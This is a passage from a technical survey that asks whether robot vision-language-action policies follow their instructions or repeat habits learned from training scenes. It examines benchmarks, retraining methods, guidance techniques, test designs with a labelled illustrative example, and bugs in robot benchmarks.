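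Their explanation is plausible, and it extends the earlier point about scenes that identify their task. When several cups are on a table, the conditional entropy of the task given the state, $H(T \mid s)$, is high at the start of a demonstration because the state doesn't show which cup the person will take. Once the gripper is at the green cup, $H(T \mid s) \approx 0$, and a policy can fit the rest of the data by using the arm's position instead of the instruction. Demonstrating many tasks in one scene therefore removes the habit only for the early part of the movement. This agrees with Jang and colleagues' measurements on LIBERO's Goal suite, where changing the instruction made little difference to GR00T-N1.7's movements by step 75.

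A robot may also continue towards the old target for more mundane reasons. Many policies generate a sequence of movements and carry it out before processing new input. The models that Abbas and colleagues tested produce 32 actions at a time and execute 15 per second, so a new instruction could have no effect for about two seconds. Demonstrations also rarely include backing away from an object without grasping it, so a robot that stays with the green cup might be unable to withdraw smoothly, whatever its goal.

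Recognising the cups was probably not the problem. In a separate set of 295 real rollouts with fixed instructions, GE-Act 2.0 completed the task in 72.9% and touched the specified object or container and no other in 83.1%. This second figure, the *follow score*, was at least 90% when the instruction identified the target by colour, but 13% for picking and 27% for placing when it used order, as in "second from the left". The follow score is stricter than INT-ACT's intention score because touching a second object counts as failure, and for placing tasks it also covers the destination. It could be used to measure performance in the cup demonstration if it were applied from the moment of the switch.

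The shoebox demonstration is supposed to set the instruction against the convention that shoes go into shoeboxes, but nobody showed that GE-Act 2.0 had learned this convention. If the model would never have put the shoe in the box without being asked, then the instruction to put a cup there was an ordinary request with no habit to override. Running the same scene with an empty instruction, as Jang and colleagues did on LIBERO, would show what the robot does by default.

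### Three sources of habit

A robot's habits can come from at least three sources. Changing the scene should remove habits tied to the scene, and resetting the arm should remove habits tied to the arm's state, but neither should remove general associations from pretraining.

| Source | Example | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| General associations from pretraining | shoes belong in shoeboxes, plates are for putting things on | neither a new scene nor a new arm position |
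| The usual task of a fine-tuning scene | the bowl goes on the plate in a LIBERO scene | a different scene with the same objects |
| A movement already begun | a gripper at the green cup closes on it | returning the arm to its starting position |

LIBERO-CF and LangGap mainly test the second source, because each rollout begins from the usual starting position in a scene with a practised task. GE-Act 2.0 was not fine-tuned on the tested scenes, so its cup switches concern the third source and its shoebox example concerns the first. The second and third sources were both present when the robot put the apple on the tray and then added the banana unasked. It had learned the sequence in that scene, and completing the first half may have triggered the rest.

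General associations are the hardest to demonstrate. The two versions of π0 in INT-ACT provide weak evidence of one. The version with broad robot pretraining grasped the plate in 14% of rollouts, and the version without it did so in 72%. Perhaps the pretraining data, in which robots seldom lift plates, made the model less likely to grasp one, and training on BridgeV2 did not remove that tendency, much as the maze agents of Brown and Young kept preferences from their first goal. But the two versions also represented actions differently. The released, pretrained model pads each action to 32 numbers to suit many kinds of robot, while the other used only the seven that this robot needs. Fang, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out the padding improved performance. The pretrained version was also worse at grasping on the ordinary tasks, so a general loss of skill could explain some of the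 difference.

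## What changes when the training correlation is broken

If a policy takes the usual object because its demonstrations never separated that object from the instructed one, then retraining it on demonstrations that do separate them should fix the failure. Other failures should remain, since learning to find the bowl in new places gives a robot no new reason to attend to the word "mug". Retraining on altered data therefore tests the explanation for the failure, as moving the coin in some of CoinRun's training levels did. If retraining improved everything equally, that would suggest the policy had just needed more training.

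### Two ways to extend the demonstrations

In the toy case, the bowl is on the left and the mug is on the right. An experimenter can keep this scene and add demonstrations of reaching right for "lift the mug", or swap the objects and add demonstrations of reaching right for "lift the bowl". The table shows which of the four rules still fit the data after each addition.

| Rule | Same scene, new instruction added | Same instruction, swapped scene added |
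|---|---|---|
| Lift what the sentence names | fits | fits |
| Lift the bowl, whatever the sentence | ruled out | fits |
| Go to the left-hand place | ruled out | ruled out |
| Replay the movement tied to the sentence | fits, with a second entry in the table | ruled out |

Researchers have tried adding new instructions and adding new scenes, but neither is enough alone. A robot given new instructions in a fixed scene can still succeed by matching each sentence to a memorized movement, and one given the same instruction in new scenes can still succeed by always reaching for the same object, such as a bowl.

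### New instructions for old recordings

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, kept the camera images and added new instructions and movements. Their argument uses mutual information, $I(a;\ell \mid o)$, which measures how much the instruction $\ell$ reveals about the action $a$ once the observation $o$ is known. If each scene comes with one task, this is zero, and a policy loses nothing by ignoring language. If a scene comes with four equally common instructions that each require a different movement, it is two bits. They don't calculate it directly but give a lower bound,

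$$I(a;\ell \mid o) \ge H(c \mid o) - H(c \mid \ell, o),$$

where $c$ is a simple command such as "turn left". The bound is high if many commands occur at each observation and the full instruction makes clear which one applies. That a policy will follow language better when this quantity is larger is an assumption, as they acknowledge.

The navigation data came from recordings of several kinds of robot driving indoors and outdoors. A program cut each recording wherever the robot turned and labelled the pieces with simple commands. At each cut, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the image and proposed something else the robot could have done, such as turning right at an orange table, along with the matching command. A small policy trained only on the simple commands then generated eight steps of movement. This produced 86,000 alternative endings without any new driving. Human judges considered only about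 70% of the counterfactual labels correct.

Glossop and colleagues trained two VLAs that differed only in whether their training data included the alternative endings, then tested each on a real robot, running 27 tasks five times each. They report a gain of 27%, but their task-by-task results add up to 68 successes in 135 trials with the alternative endings and 23 in 135 without. Those are success rates of 50% and 17%, a gain of 33 percentage points.

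The gain varied widely by type of instruction. On instructions to keep moving along something, such as a wall or a row of benches, successes rose from 2 to 27 of 45. On instructions that specify a place relative to an object, they rose only from 14 to 17. Ten of the 14 successes without the added data came from passing a pillar on the instructed side, five times on the left and five on the right. If the robot started from the same position for both instructions, a policy that ignored language could not have done this, so the VLA without the added data must have used the instruction in this task. The VLA with the added data passed the pillar correctly in only 2 of 10 trials.

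A smaller network without a vision-language backbone, trained on the augmented data, succeeded in 44 of 135 trials, fewer than the VLA trained on the same data but almost twice as many as the VLA trained without the added data. In this comparison, the added data helped more than the pretrained backbone.

The experiment has no control trained on an equal amount of extra ordinary data, so part of the improvement may come from more training examples. The manipulation experiment partly addresses this by testing the same tasks with and without *distractors*, other objects that make more than one task plausible. Glossop and colleagues applied the method to 60,000 recordings from the Bridge collection. For example, if a robot had put corn in a pot while a plate was also in view, the new instruction could ask for the corn to be put on the plate. The team then ran six tasks, ten times each, in both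 conditions.

| Training data | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions only | 32 of 60 | 19 of 60 |
| With counterfactual instructions | 35 of 60 | 32 of 60 |

Without distractors, the two policies did about equally well, so the added data had not made the arm much more skilful. With distractors, the ordinary policy lost 13 successes and the other lost 3. This is the pattern to expect if the new data mainly taught the policy to use the instruction when the scene leaves the task open. (Glossop and colleagues print 35 successes with distractors and a gain of 27%, but the six rows in their table add up to 32, which makes the gain 22 points.)

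Results on individual tasks are less consistent. With distractors, the ordinary policy put the mushroom on the plate in 8 of 10 trials when asked to, but never put it in the pot or on the cloth when asked to do that. A habit of using the plate would produce these scores if all three destinations were in view, although Glossop and colleagues describe the policy as wavering between options. The policy with the added data put the mushroom in the pot in 8 of 10 trials with distractors and 3 of 10 without. Extra objects should not make that task easier, so ten trials per task are evidently too few to rule out large effects of chance.

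The method also provides no images of what the robot would have seen if it had left the recorded path. In the navigation tests, success fell from 63% to about 40% when a person walked in front of the robot, often because the robot avoided the person and then failed to return to its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the missing images may be one reason.

### Five new tasks among forty-five

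LangGap's new instructions also keep the scene fixed. Hou and Zhao retrained π0.5 on some of them, with much less encouraging results.

| Tasks in training | New tasks tested | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | the same one | 3.75% | 90% |
| 1 original and 5 new | the same 5 | 0% | 28% |
| 40 original and 5 new | the same 5 | 0% | 4% |
| 40 original and 16 new | the same 16 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

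The 90% is nine successes in ten rollouts, and Hou and Zhao attribute it to memorisation. The policy was retrained on a single task in a single scene, so it could succeed without using the instruction. In terms of the toy case, the retraining may have replaced "always lift the bowl" with "always lift the mug". Testing this would require giving the retrained policy the scene's original instruction and checking whether it returned to the original task.

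A policy that ignores language could still score 28%, though less easily. If all the tasks share a scene, a policy that always performed the same one of the five new tasks would score 20%, or 10 successes in 50 rollouts. The observed 14 successes are too close to 10 to rule this out.

When Hou and Zhao added the original LIBERO tasks to the training set, success on the same five new tasks fell to 4%, which they call dilution. The new tasks may have received too little practice, since they went from five of six training tasks to five of 45 while the number of training steps stayed at 200,000. Another possible reason is that most of the added scenes had only one task each, which again rewards a policy for inferring the task from the scene. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but increasing the number of steps in proportion to the number of tasks would have kept the amount of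 practice per task equal.

After retraining with 16 new tasks, the policy did hardly better than the original model on the tasks it had practised. On the full set of 59, it scored 20.4%, down from 21.4%, and its success rate with new destinations reached only 5%. Supplying the missing distinction was not enough here. The diagnosis could be wrong, but the training could also be at fault, since it adjusted only a small set of added parameters and processed eight examples at a time.

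### The same instruction in a mirrored scene

Chen, Hou and colleagues propose *Equivariant Counterfactual Training* (ECT) as a remedy, which changes the scene but keeps the instruction. In LIBERO, they apply the same reflection to the object positions and the recorded gripper path, then have a controller follow the new path in the simulator. They keep the new demonstration only if it completes the task. An instruction that always required reaching to one side for the bowl now sometimes requires reaching to the other.

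Training can draw these demonstrations at random, or it can put each original and its mirrored counterpart into the same update and add up their errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECT}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(s,\ell,a) + L(s',\ell,a')\big].$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are the original scene and action, $s'$ and $a'$ are their mirrored versions, and $L$ is the ordinary imitation error. For the main comparison, they fine-tuned π0.5 with and without ECT, keeping its language model frozen and using the same number of steps and batch size. Each figure is a percentage averaged over three training runs.

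| Suite | Swap: ordinary data | Swap: ECT | Changed task: ordinary data | Changed task: ECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7 | 74.4 | 22.3 | 22.1 |
| Object | 38.3 | 70.8 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Goal | 41.3 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 35.7 |
| Long | 12.7 | 34.7 | 19.5 | 22.5 |
| Average | 36 | 59 | 21 | 28 |

Success rose by an average of 23 points on swaps, which the new data address, and 7 points on changed tasks. It stayed about the same on the original tasks and on reworded instructions. Most of the gain on swaps comes from the data, since random sampling of the same demonstrations already gives 56% success.

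Adding more ordinary demonstrations had no such effect. When Chen, Hou and colleagues increased them from 25% to 100% of the set, swap success barely changed on three suites and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% on Object. Each point in that comparison is one training run, so the fall may be partly noise, but nothing suggests that more ordinary demonstrations help. After further reinforcement learning in the usual scenes, the ordinary policy's swap and changed-task scores all stayed within four points of where they started. Following the instruction and following the habit both succeed in those scenes, so rewarding success doesn't favor either one.

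The swap scores do not show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right object. Training on mirrored scenes could also have made the policy better at reaching in general, because it gives the arm practice at reaching places it rarely visited before. π0.5 had trouble with distant targets even when nothing stood in their old place. The policy did not just practise the test layouts, since every swapped layout was farther from the mirrored training layouts than ordinary starting positions are from the original ones.

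GR00T-N1.7 benefited less. After training on the mirrored data for all four suites, it went from 1.2% to 38.2% on Spatial swaps but only from 0% to 7% on Object swaps. Some of the improvement may come from training on the four suites together, which the original models had not done.

### Four hundred demonstrations on a real arm

In the real-robot experiment, Chen, Hou and colleagues trained a UR5e arm to put one of four objects in a box, using 100 demonstrations per object for every policy. One π0.5 policy learned from all 100 in a single layout, and the ECT policies learned from 25 in each of four layouts. The researchers then moved the objects and the box to positions that occurred in none of the layouts.

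| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Unseen positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Two cans swapped | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

The improvement with unseen positions is large, and extra demonstrations can't explain it. But four layouts cover much more of the table than one, so the improvement again reflects both better reaching and better choice of target.

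The test with swapped cans gives better evidence about choice. A coffee can and a Coke can exchanged places, and the one-layout policy failed in 16 of 20 trials even though it had practised reaching both places a hundred times. For the policies trained on several layouts, Chen, Hou and colleagues used versions trained without the test arrangement, so familiarity with it gave them no advantage. The table counts only completed tasks, so some of the one-layout policy's failures may still have been poor grasps of a can in its new place.

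### When the new scene looks like the old one

When Chen, Hou and colleagues first mirrored the Object suite's scenes from front to back, training with the mirrored data cut success on the ordinary tasks from 94% to 24%. They attribute the drop to the most prominent objects staying in similar parts of the image while the required reach changed. The policy then had two conflicting demonstrations for what looked like the same situation, and neither the instruction nor the image determined which movement was correct.

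Variations on the construction support this. Success stayed at 93% with a left-to-right reflection, which moves the landmarks across the image. It stayed at 97% with a front-to-back reflection that also shifted the objects, so front-to-back reaches were not too difficult in themselves. New demonstrations therefore have to change the correct action and make that change visible to the robot.

One result from the same trial runs counts against a simple version of the diagnosis. These runs trained only a small set of added parameters, on one suite at a time. The left-to-right data raised swap success from 0% to just 1%, and no construction got above 12%. The main comparison, which trained more of the network on all four suites together, reached 71% on Object. So the missing distinction is at most one of the things a policy needs. This may also be relevant to LangGap's poor results, which come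 from similarly light fine-tuning.

### Destinations but not objects

The most specific evidence comes from repeating the labelled tests on Goal and Spatial with an ECT-trained policy. When the instruction named a new destination in a Spatial scene, the official π0.5 completed the old placement in 29 of 30 rollouts, compared with 3 of 30 after ECT. When the instruction named a new object, the robot still took the bowl and completed the old task in 21 of 30 rollouts after ECT, compared with 22 of 30 before.

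The toy case predicts this, because the habit of lifting the bowl regardless of the instruction still works however many scenes are swapped. All the Spatial instructions name the same black bowl, even in the mirrored scenes. The same isn't true of destinations, because the training set for all four suites includes the Goal tasks, in which the same destination word now goes with different places.

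The Goal suite's instructions, by contrast, do name different objects. When an object name was changed, the policy still performed the original task in 13 of 33 rollouts before ECT and 3 of 33 after. Of the two suites, the policy's response to object names thus improved only in the one where those names had mattered in training.

The fall from 29 to 3 is only in completions of the old task, so the other 27 rollouts were not necessarily successes. In a third of all 30, the path was still closest to a demonstration of the original task. On LIBERO-PRO's own changed tasks in Spatial, ECT made no difference. The fall also may not be due to ECT alone, because the official model trained all its parameters and the ECT model kept its language model frozen. That difference can matter a great deal by itself. With ordinary data, the frozen version scores 38% on Object swaps and the official one 18%.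 It is less clear why freezing would affect destinations and spare object names.

### Amplifying what the instruction adds

Retraining shows that a policy can learn to follow an instruction, not whether it was already inclined to. *Counterfactual Action Guidance*, from Fang and colleagues, approaches that question by leaving the policy's parameters alone. At each decision, they compute one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The difference between them is what the instruction contributes, and they multiply it by a factor $\omega$:

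$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

With $\omega = 1$, the robot behaves as usual. Suppose the gripper is at 0, the usual bowl is 10 cm to the left, at −10, and the mug is 10 cm to the right, at +10. Without an instruction, the policy proposes moving to −10. Told to lift the mug, it proposes −2, which is a considerable shift but still on the bowl's side. With $\omega = 1.5$, the result is

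$$-10 + 1.5 \times \big(-2 - (-10)\big) = +2,$$

and the arm starts towards the mug. With $\omega = 3$, the result is +14, beyond the mug, which illustrates why Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance makes the arm inaccurate. And if the instruction has no effect, the difference is zero and no value of $\omega$ helps.

The movement without an instruction can come from the same policy with its instruction deleted, or from a second model trained on images alone. Fang and colleagues used $\omega = 1.5$ for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF and got these averages, in per cent:

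| | Touched instructed object | Completed instructed task | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| Guidance, instruction deleted | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Guidance, separate image model | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

The second model never received an instruction, so it can't have supplied the meaning of "mug". The improvement must come from something the original policy already computed from the instruction. This is good evidence that in some rollouts the instruction did push π0.5 towards the right object, but the habit had a stronger effect. OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the scene, gained much less. Even with $\omega = 3$, it touched the instructed object in only 11.3% of rollouts, up from 4.7%.

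Guidance reduced completions of the usual task by 25 points but raised completions of the instructed task by only 8.5, so many rollouts went from finishing the wrong task to finishing neither. Some of the extra contacts could even be accidental, if guidance pushed the arm off its usual course. Researchers could measure how often that happens by amplifying the effect of an unrelated instruction by the same amount.

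On the real arm, Fang and colleagues combined guidance with different amounts of training on the rarely practised tasks. The usual task in each scene always had 20 demonstrations. The table combines results from four tasks, with ten trials each: the left cup, the right cup, the cup on the plate and the cup in the basket.

| Demonstrations of each rare task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
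|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

With no demonstrations, all eight guided successes came from putting the cup on the plate, the only one of the four tasks that the robot could sometimes do unaided. On the other three, guidance produced no successes until the policy had seen a demonstration. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill the policy lacks. The table also shows that a small amount of data can make a difference. Two demonstrations against 20 raised unguided success from 3 to 22, whereas LangGap's five new tasks had almost no effect when mixed with 40 others. Pretraining on real robots gave π0.5 an advantage here.

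Fang and colleagues also tried a common alternative. They fine-tuned a single policy with the instruction randomly left out of some examples and used it for both movements. On CF-Spatial, contact with the instructed object fell from 39.3% to 9.5%, and contact with the usual object rose from 61.3% to 89.3%. Leaving out instructions forces the policy to predict the demonstrated movement from the scene alone, which strengthens the correlation that the other interventions weaken. The habit grew stronger despite guidance, which further supports the diagnosis.

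### Steering a frozen policy from outside

*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the policy unchanged but gives most decisions to a language model that acts as a planner. The planner reads the task, examines camera and depth images, and selects from a short list of operations. Most are scripted, such as moving the gripper to a position, turning it or opening it. One operation briefly runs a frozen VLA for grasping and other contact with objects. If a grasp fails, the planner can reposition the arm and try again.

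The LIBERO-PRO test used a version of π0.5 that, judging by its name, had been trained on all 130 LIBERO tasks. Alone, this policy succeeded in 50.0% of rollouts with swaps and changed tasks. Combining the same frozen policy with a planner raised the success rate to 82.4% with Claude Code and 72.1% with Codex. On the ordinary tasks, adding Claude Code made almost no difference (95.3% without it, 96.0% with it).

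This does show that the frozen policy could grasp the requested objects in many of the altered scenes once the arm was in a suitable position, so its failures there were not all due to an inability to grasp. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also show the policy repeating the standard behaviour when a new instruction names a different target in an otherwise similar scene. They show the combined system completing the same task.

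Success with the planner's help doesn't show that the VLA could have done the whole task if it had chosen the correct target. The planner identified the target and brought the gripper to it, so the VLA may have needed only to close the gripper on whatever was in front of it. Repeated attempts also help with failures unrelated to the goal. In most successful LIBERO-PRO rollouts, a scripted operation rather than the VLA completed the task, typically by carrying the object to its destination or releasing it there.

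Before the test, the planner could also practice on one starting state of each task, with unlimited resets within a time budget, and save the sequence of operations that worked. Without the saved sequences, success on Goal fell from 87% to 79% for changed tasks and from 87% to 31% for swaps, below the 42% that the frozen policy achieved alone on those swaps. The planner could therefore choose the right target from the instruction almost immediately, but it needed practice to get the arm and the frozen policy to act on that choice in a rearranged scene.

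## Which designs isolate the choice of goal, and which confounds remain

Separating all the explanations for why a robot lifts the wrong object takes several test conditions used together. An example with a bowl and a mug shows which conditions are needed.

Suppose a robot has practised in a scene with a bowl on the left, a mug on the right and a tin at the back, always with the instruction "lift the bowl". In a second scene it practised "lift the mug" with the mug at the back, and in a third it practised "lift the tin" with the tin on the right. It has therefore grasped all three objects, reached to all three places and acted on all three sentences, though it has never lifted a mug on the right. Seven explanations could account for what it does next:

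- It follows the instruction.
- It does the scene's usual task and lifts the bowl, whatever the sentence.
- It goes to the usual place, on the left, and takes what stands there.
- The sentence selects a learned movement, which is a reach to wherever the named object stood when the robot practised that sentence.
- It can't tell the mug from the bowl by sight, so it goes by place.
- It doesn't know the word "mug", so it does the usual task.
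- It goes for the right object but can't carry out the movement outside the object's practised place.

The table shows which object the gripper should close on under each explanation. In the pointing check, the experimenter shows the robot's vision-language model a camera image and asks it to mark the mug.

| Condition | Follows instruction | Usual task | Usual place | Sentence selects movement | Can't tell mug from bowl | Doesn't know "mug" | Can't carry it out |
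|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual layout, "lift the mug" | mug | bowl | bowl | tin | bowl | bowl | mug, no lift |
| Bowl and mug swapped, "lift the bowl" | bowl | bowl | mug | mug | mug | bowl | bowl, no lift |
| Swapped, mug also shifted 10 cm, "lift the bowl" | bowl | bowl | mug or empty spot | mug or empty spot | mug | bowl | bowl, no lift |
| Bowl removed, "lift the mug" | mug | nothing | empty spot | tin | mug | any object | mug, no lift |
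| Bowl removed, "lift the tin" | tin | nothing | empty spot | mug | tin | tin | tin, no lift |
| Tin removed, "lift the mug" | mug | bowl | bowl | empty spot | bowl | bowl | mug, no lift |
| Usual layout, "pick up the mug" | mug | bowl | bowl | tin, or another learned reach | bowl | bowl | mug, no lift |
| Pointing check | mug | mug | mug | mug | bowl or mug | any object | mug |

### What each condition separates

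Giving the robot a new instruction in a familiar scene shows whether it follows the instruction, reaches where it used to, or reaches the right object but then fails. If it reaches for its usual target, such as a bowl, the test doesn't show why. The robot may be repeating the usual task, returning to the usual place, failing to recognize the object named in the instruction, or failing to understand the word for it.

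Swapping the objects' positions separates the usual task from the usual place. On its own, this test can't show that a robot follows instructions, because a robot that always lifts the bowl also passes. If a robot reaches left, the test also can't show whether it does so out of habit or because the wording of the instruction triggers that movement.

Together, the two conditions distinguish most of the explanations. A robot that follows instructions takes the mug in the first condition and the bowl in the second. One that does the usual task takes the bowl both times, one that goes to the usual place takes the bowl and then the mug, and one whose movements depend on the sentence takes the tin and then the mug. However, a robot that doesn't know the word "mug" makes the same choices as one that does the usual task, and a robot that confuses the two objects makes the same choices as one that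 goes to the usual place. The pointing check is meant to distinguish the explanations in each pair.

Removing the bowl doesn't by itself show whether it was drawing the arm away, because a robot that confuses bowls with mugs would also take the mug, and one that doesn't know the word "mug" might take it by luck. Asking for the tin in the same cleared scene helps, because a robot that ignores the instruction would do the same thing for both requests. A robot that uses the instruction to select a learned movement would take the wrong object each time, since the tin now stands where the mug stood in the mug's own scene, and the mug stands where the tin stood in the tin's.

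The other conditions are controls. Removing the tin shows how much a less crowded table helps by itself. The paraphrase shows whether the result depends on the exact wording of the instruction. The small shift, as in the tests by Chen, Hou and colleagues, shows whether the arm repeats a fixed path or adjusts to what it sees.

### Twenty trials per condition

All the counts in the next table are invented. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, which show the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a count. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$, the interval is

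$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Condition | Went for the instructed object | Went elsewhere | Interval for the instructed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual layout, "lift the mug" | 4 of 20 | bowl 15, tin 1 | 8–42% |
| Swapped, "lift the bowl" | 4 of 20 | mug 16 | 8–42% |
| Swapped and shifted, "lift the bowl" | 3 of 20 | shifted mug 16, empty spot 1 | 5–36% |
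| Bowl removed, "lift the mug" | 13 of 20 | tin 4, empty spot 3 | 43–82% |
| Bowl removed, "lift the tin" | 14 of 20 | mug 3, empty spot 3 | 48–85% |
| Tin removed, "lift the mug" | 5 of 20 | bowl 15 | 11–47% |
| Usual layout, "pick up the mug" | 3 of 20 | bowl 16, tin 1 | 5–36% |
| Pointing check | 18 of 20 | bowl 2 | 70–97% |

The first two rows are consistent with a habit of going to the usual place. They could also mean that the robot can't tell the mug from the bowl, but the pointing check makes that unlikely. In the third row, the arm usually closed on the mug in its shifted position, which shows that it adjusts its reach by sight.

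Removing the bowl raised choices of the mug from 4 to 13, while removing the tin raised them only to 5. The intervals for 13 and 5 overlap slightly, but combining them gives a difference of 9 to 62 percentage points, which excludes zero, so a less crowded table is unlikely to explain the improvement. The robot was also using the name, because with the bowl gone it went for the mug 13 times when asked for the mug and 3 times when asked for the tin.

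Suppose that when the robot went for the mug, it also lifted it in 12 of 13 trials. The best reading, which depends on more than one row, is then that this robot can see the mug, connect it with its name and lift it, but usually goes for an object in the usual place instead.

Twenty trials are enough to detect large effects like these, but not to show whether 3, 4 and 5 successes reflect different true rates. Tests on real robots usually use ten trials, and *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting uncertainty for one task at about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%.

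The intervals also assume that trials are independent. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, two runs of OpenVLA-OFT from the same 500 starting states had different outcomes in only 4% of rollouts. With such a policy, ten trials from one starting state give hardly more information than one trial. The 20 trials should therefore use 20 different arrangements, and preferably several pairs of objects, since a result for one bowl and one mug may not hold for a plate and a bottle.

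### Combinations that nobody demonstrated

The test battery limits the problem of unpractised movements but doesn't remove it. The robot had lifted the mug at the back and the tin on the right, so lifting the mug on the right combines a familiar object and a familiar position in a new way. Some policies may be unable to do that even if they reach for the correct object.

*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) sets π0.5 a similar problem in the Goal suite of LIBERO, with instructions such as "put the wine bottle on the stove". The demonstrations include tasks that use the bottle and tasks that use the stove, but none that use both. The simulator checks whether the robot completes the instructed task, a practised task with the same object, a practised task with the same destination, another practised task or none of these. When a failed rollout ended in a practised task, that task usually shared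 the object or the destination with the instruction.

This is more informative than a success rate. A robot that puts the bottle on its rack has probably used the words "wine bottle" but not "stove". A baseline is still necessary, because the robot's default task may share a word with the instruction. Rollouts that complete no task also remain ambiguous, because a robot that carries the bottle towards the stove and drops it is counted the same as one that never moves towards the bottle or the stove.

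### Contact and nearness as signs of choice

Recording which object the gripper touches first avoids some of this ambiguity, but a touch can be accidental, and the gripper can end up near the right object for reasons unrelated to the instruction. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* shows the value of measuring grasping and proximity separately. When objects were in regions where SmolVLA had practised with them, it successfully grasped the instructed object in 44% of rollouts, grasped any object in 57%, and ended within 5 cm of the instructed one in 100%. With held-out pairings of object and region, the rate of grasping any object fell by about half, to 31%, but the robot ended within 5 cm of the instructed object in only 2% of rollouts and never successfully grasped it.

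The same experiments also show that nearness can be a misleading measure, because a policy can score perfectly by going to the instructed object's usual place. When the regions were larger but each object still had its own, SmolVLA ended near the instructed object in 93% to 100% of rollouts. Once objects could stand anywhere on the table, this fell to 4%. The high scores had come largely from the link between each object's name and its region.

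*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* concludes that the policies can still grasp objects but fail to follow instructions. This fits the results on held-out pairings better than those on fully random layouts, where SmolVLA grasped any object in only 12% of rollouts and π0.5 in 15%. Training SmolVLA on 100,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 made no meaningful difference. In the random layouts, the policies had trouble grasping as well as choosing, so the low success rates are weak evidence of whether they followed the instructed goal.

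A good measure of choice also has to account for which object the robot would pick without being told. *APT* records how often a policy picks each object when the instruction doesn't specify one, and compares this with its picks when the instruction names a target. For the robot in the worked example, the instruction without a target would be "lift something".

### Recognition outside the control loop

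The pointing check tests the vision-language model's answer, but the robot's movements come from an action component that may not use the same information. Jiang, Cao and colleagues could read the requested object's name from policies that then went for another object. A correct answer therefore shows only that the network can identify the mug, which may not be enough to guide the arm.

*VLA-Trace* (2026) covers the target object in the camera images while the policy is controlling the robot, but leaves the real object in place. On the Object suite, π0.5 succeeded in 95.8% of rollouts with normal images. This fell to 50.2% when a mosaic covered the target, 23.0% when a black patch did, and 7.8% when the patch imitated the background. A robot that repeated a stored path would still have found the object, so these results are further evidence that π0.5 does not simply repeat one.

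These results don't show that π0.5 recognised which object it was reaching for. The mosaic hid most of the detail but left a visible patch in the right place, and the robot still succeeded half the time. It may need to see only that something graspable is there. Covering the target with a picture of another grocery item would test this better. If π0.5 still picked up the item in the usual place, the item's appearance would matter for guiding the hand but not for choosing the target.

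The removal and naming conditions of the worked example also test recognition within the control loop, but they rely on the robot following the instruction, which is what the evaluation is testing. The pointing check doesn't rely on this but may not reflect what the arm uses, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Any of these designs can fail if the robot receives the wrong sentence or the simulator checks for the wrong outcome. LIBERO-PRO's missing instructions are one of many such cases. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 22 bugs in seven robot benchmarks. They also found four design limitations, where the code works as intended but the measure leaves out something important.

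Researchers noticed that faster versions of a policy, which only approximate its calculations, sometimes scored higher than the original. To find out why, they compared the paths of objects with the region that the simulator accepts as success. They were not studying goals, but several of the faults they found could lead to false conclusions about what a robot is trying to do.

| Benchmark and task | Fault | Possible false conclusion |
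|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, stove | the robot receives "turn on the stove", but the check requires it to be off | an obedient robot looks as if it follows a habit |
| RoboTwin, bread in a skillet | some instructions ask for the left arm, but the demonstrations use the right and the check ignores which arm moves | a robot that ignores "left" seems to follow instructions |
| VLABench, selecting a painting | the sentence tells the robot to grasp a painting, while the demonstrated movement is a button press | a robot that learned the demonstrated task seems to have understood "grasp" |
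| RoboCasa, moving an object between counters | both counters can be the same object | the robot succeeds before it moves |
| RoboTwin, bottle in a bin | a bottle that the robot knocks off the table can count | an accident looks like a completed goal |
| RoboTwin, placing a shoe | the check requires a toe direction that the instruction never mentions | a robot that did what it was asked seems to have failed |

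A robot trained on instructions paired with demonstrations like those for the painting learns that the verb doesn't matter. If it then ignores a verb in a counterfactual test, the cause is in the training data, and no change to the test will reveal that.

After the fixes, π0.5 rose from 0.4% to 53.2% on the changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO's Spatial suite, and from 0.0% to 10.6% on those in its Object suite. These results are within half a percentage point of the corrected figures from Chen, Hou and colleagues. Another fault may explain some of the extreme results in LIBERO-PRO's changed environments. In one task, the benchmark replaces a living-room table with a kitchen but keeps the old object positions, so the objects start in mid-air, fall and bounce off the table.

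Physical settings can also affect the competence check. LIBERO calculates most objects' masses from their volume and one fixed density, so a plate weighs about 12 g instead of 150 g. With more realistic masses, π0.5's success at putting a mug in a microwave fell from 94% to 60%. A robot that passes a competence check in simulation may therefore have done an easier task than the instruction suggests.

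Chen, Zhou and colleagues began with tasks where a faster policy had an unexpected advantage, then looked for related faults elsewhere. This approach makes it harder to notice faults that affect every version of a policy equally. A counterfactual benchmark on which every policy scores near zero is a likely place to find such a fault. Scripted controllers, recordings and checks for whether the task is already marked successful before the robot moves would expose many of these faults.

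### Policies trained on more than LIBERO

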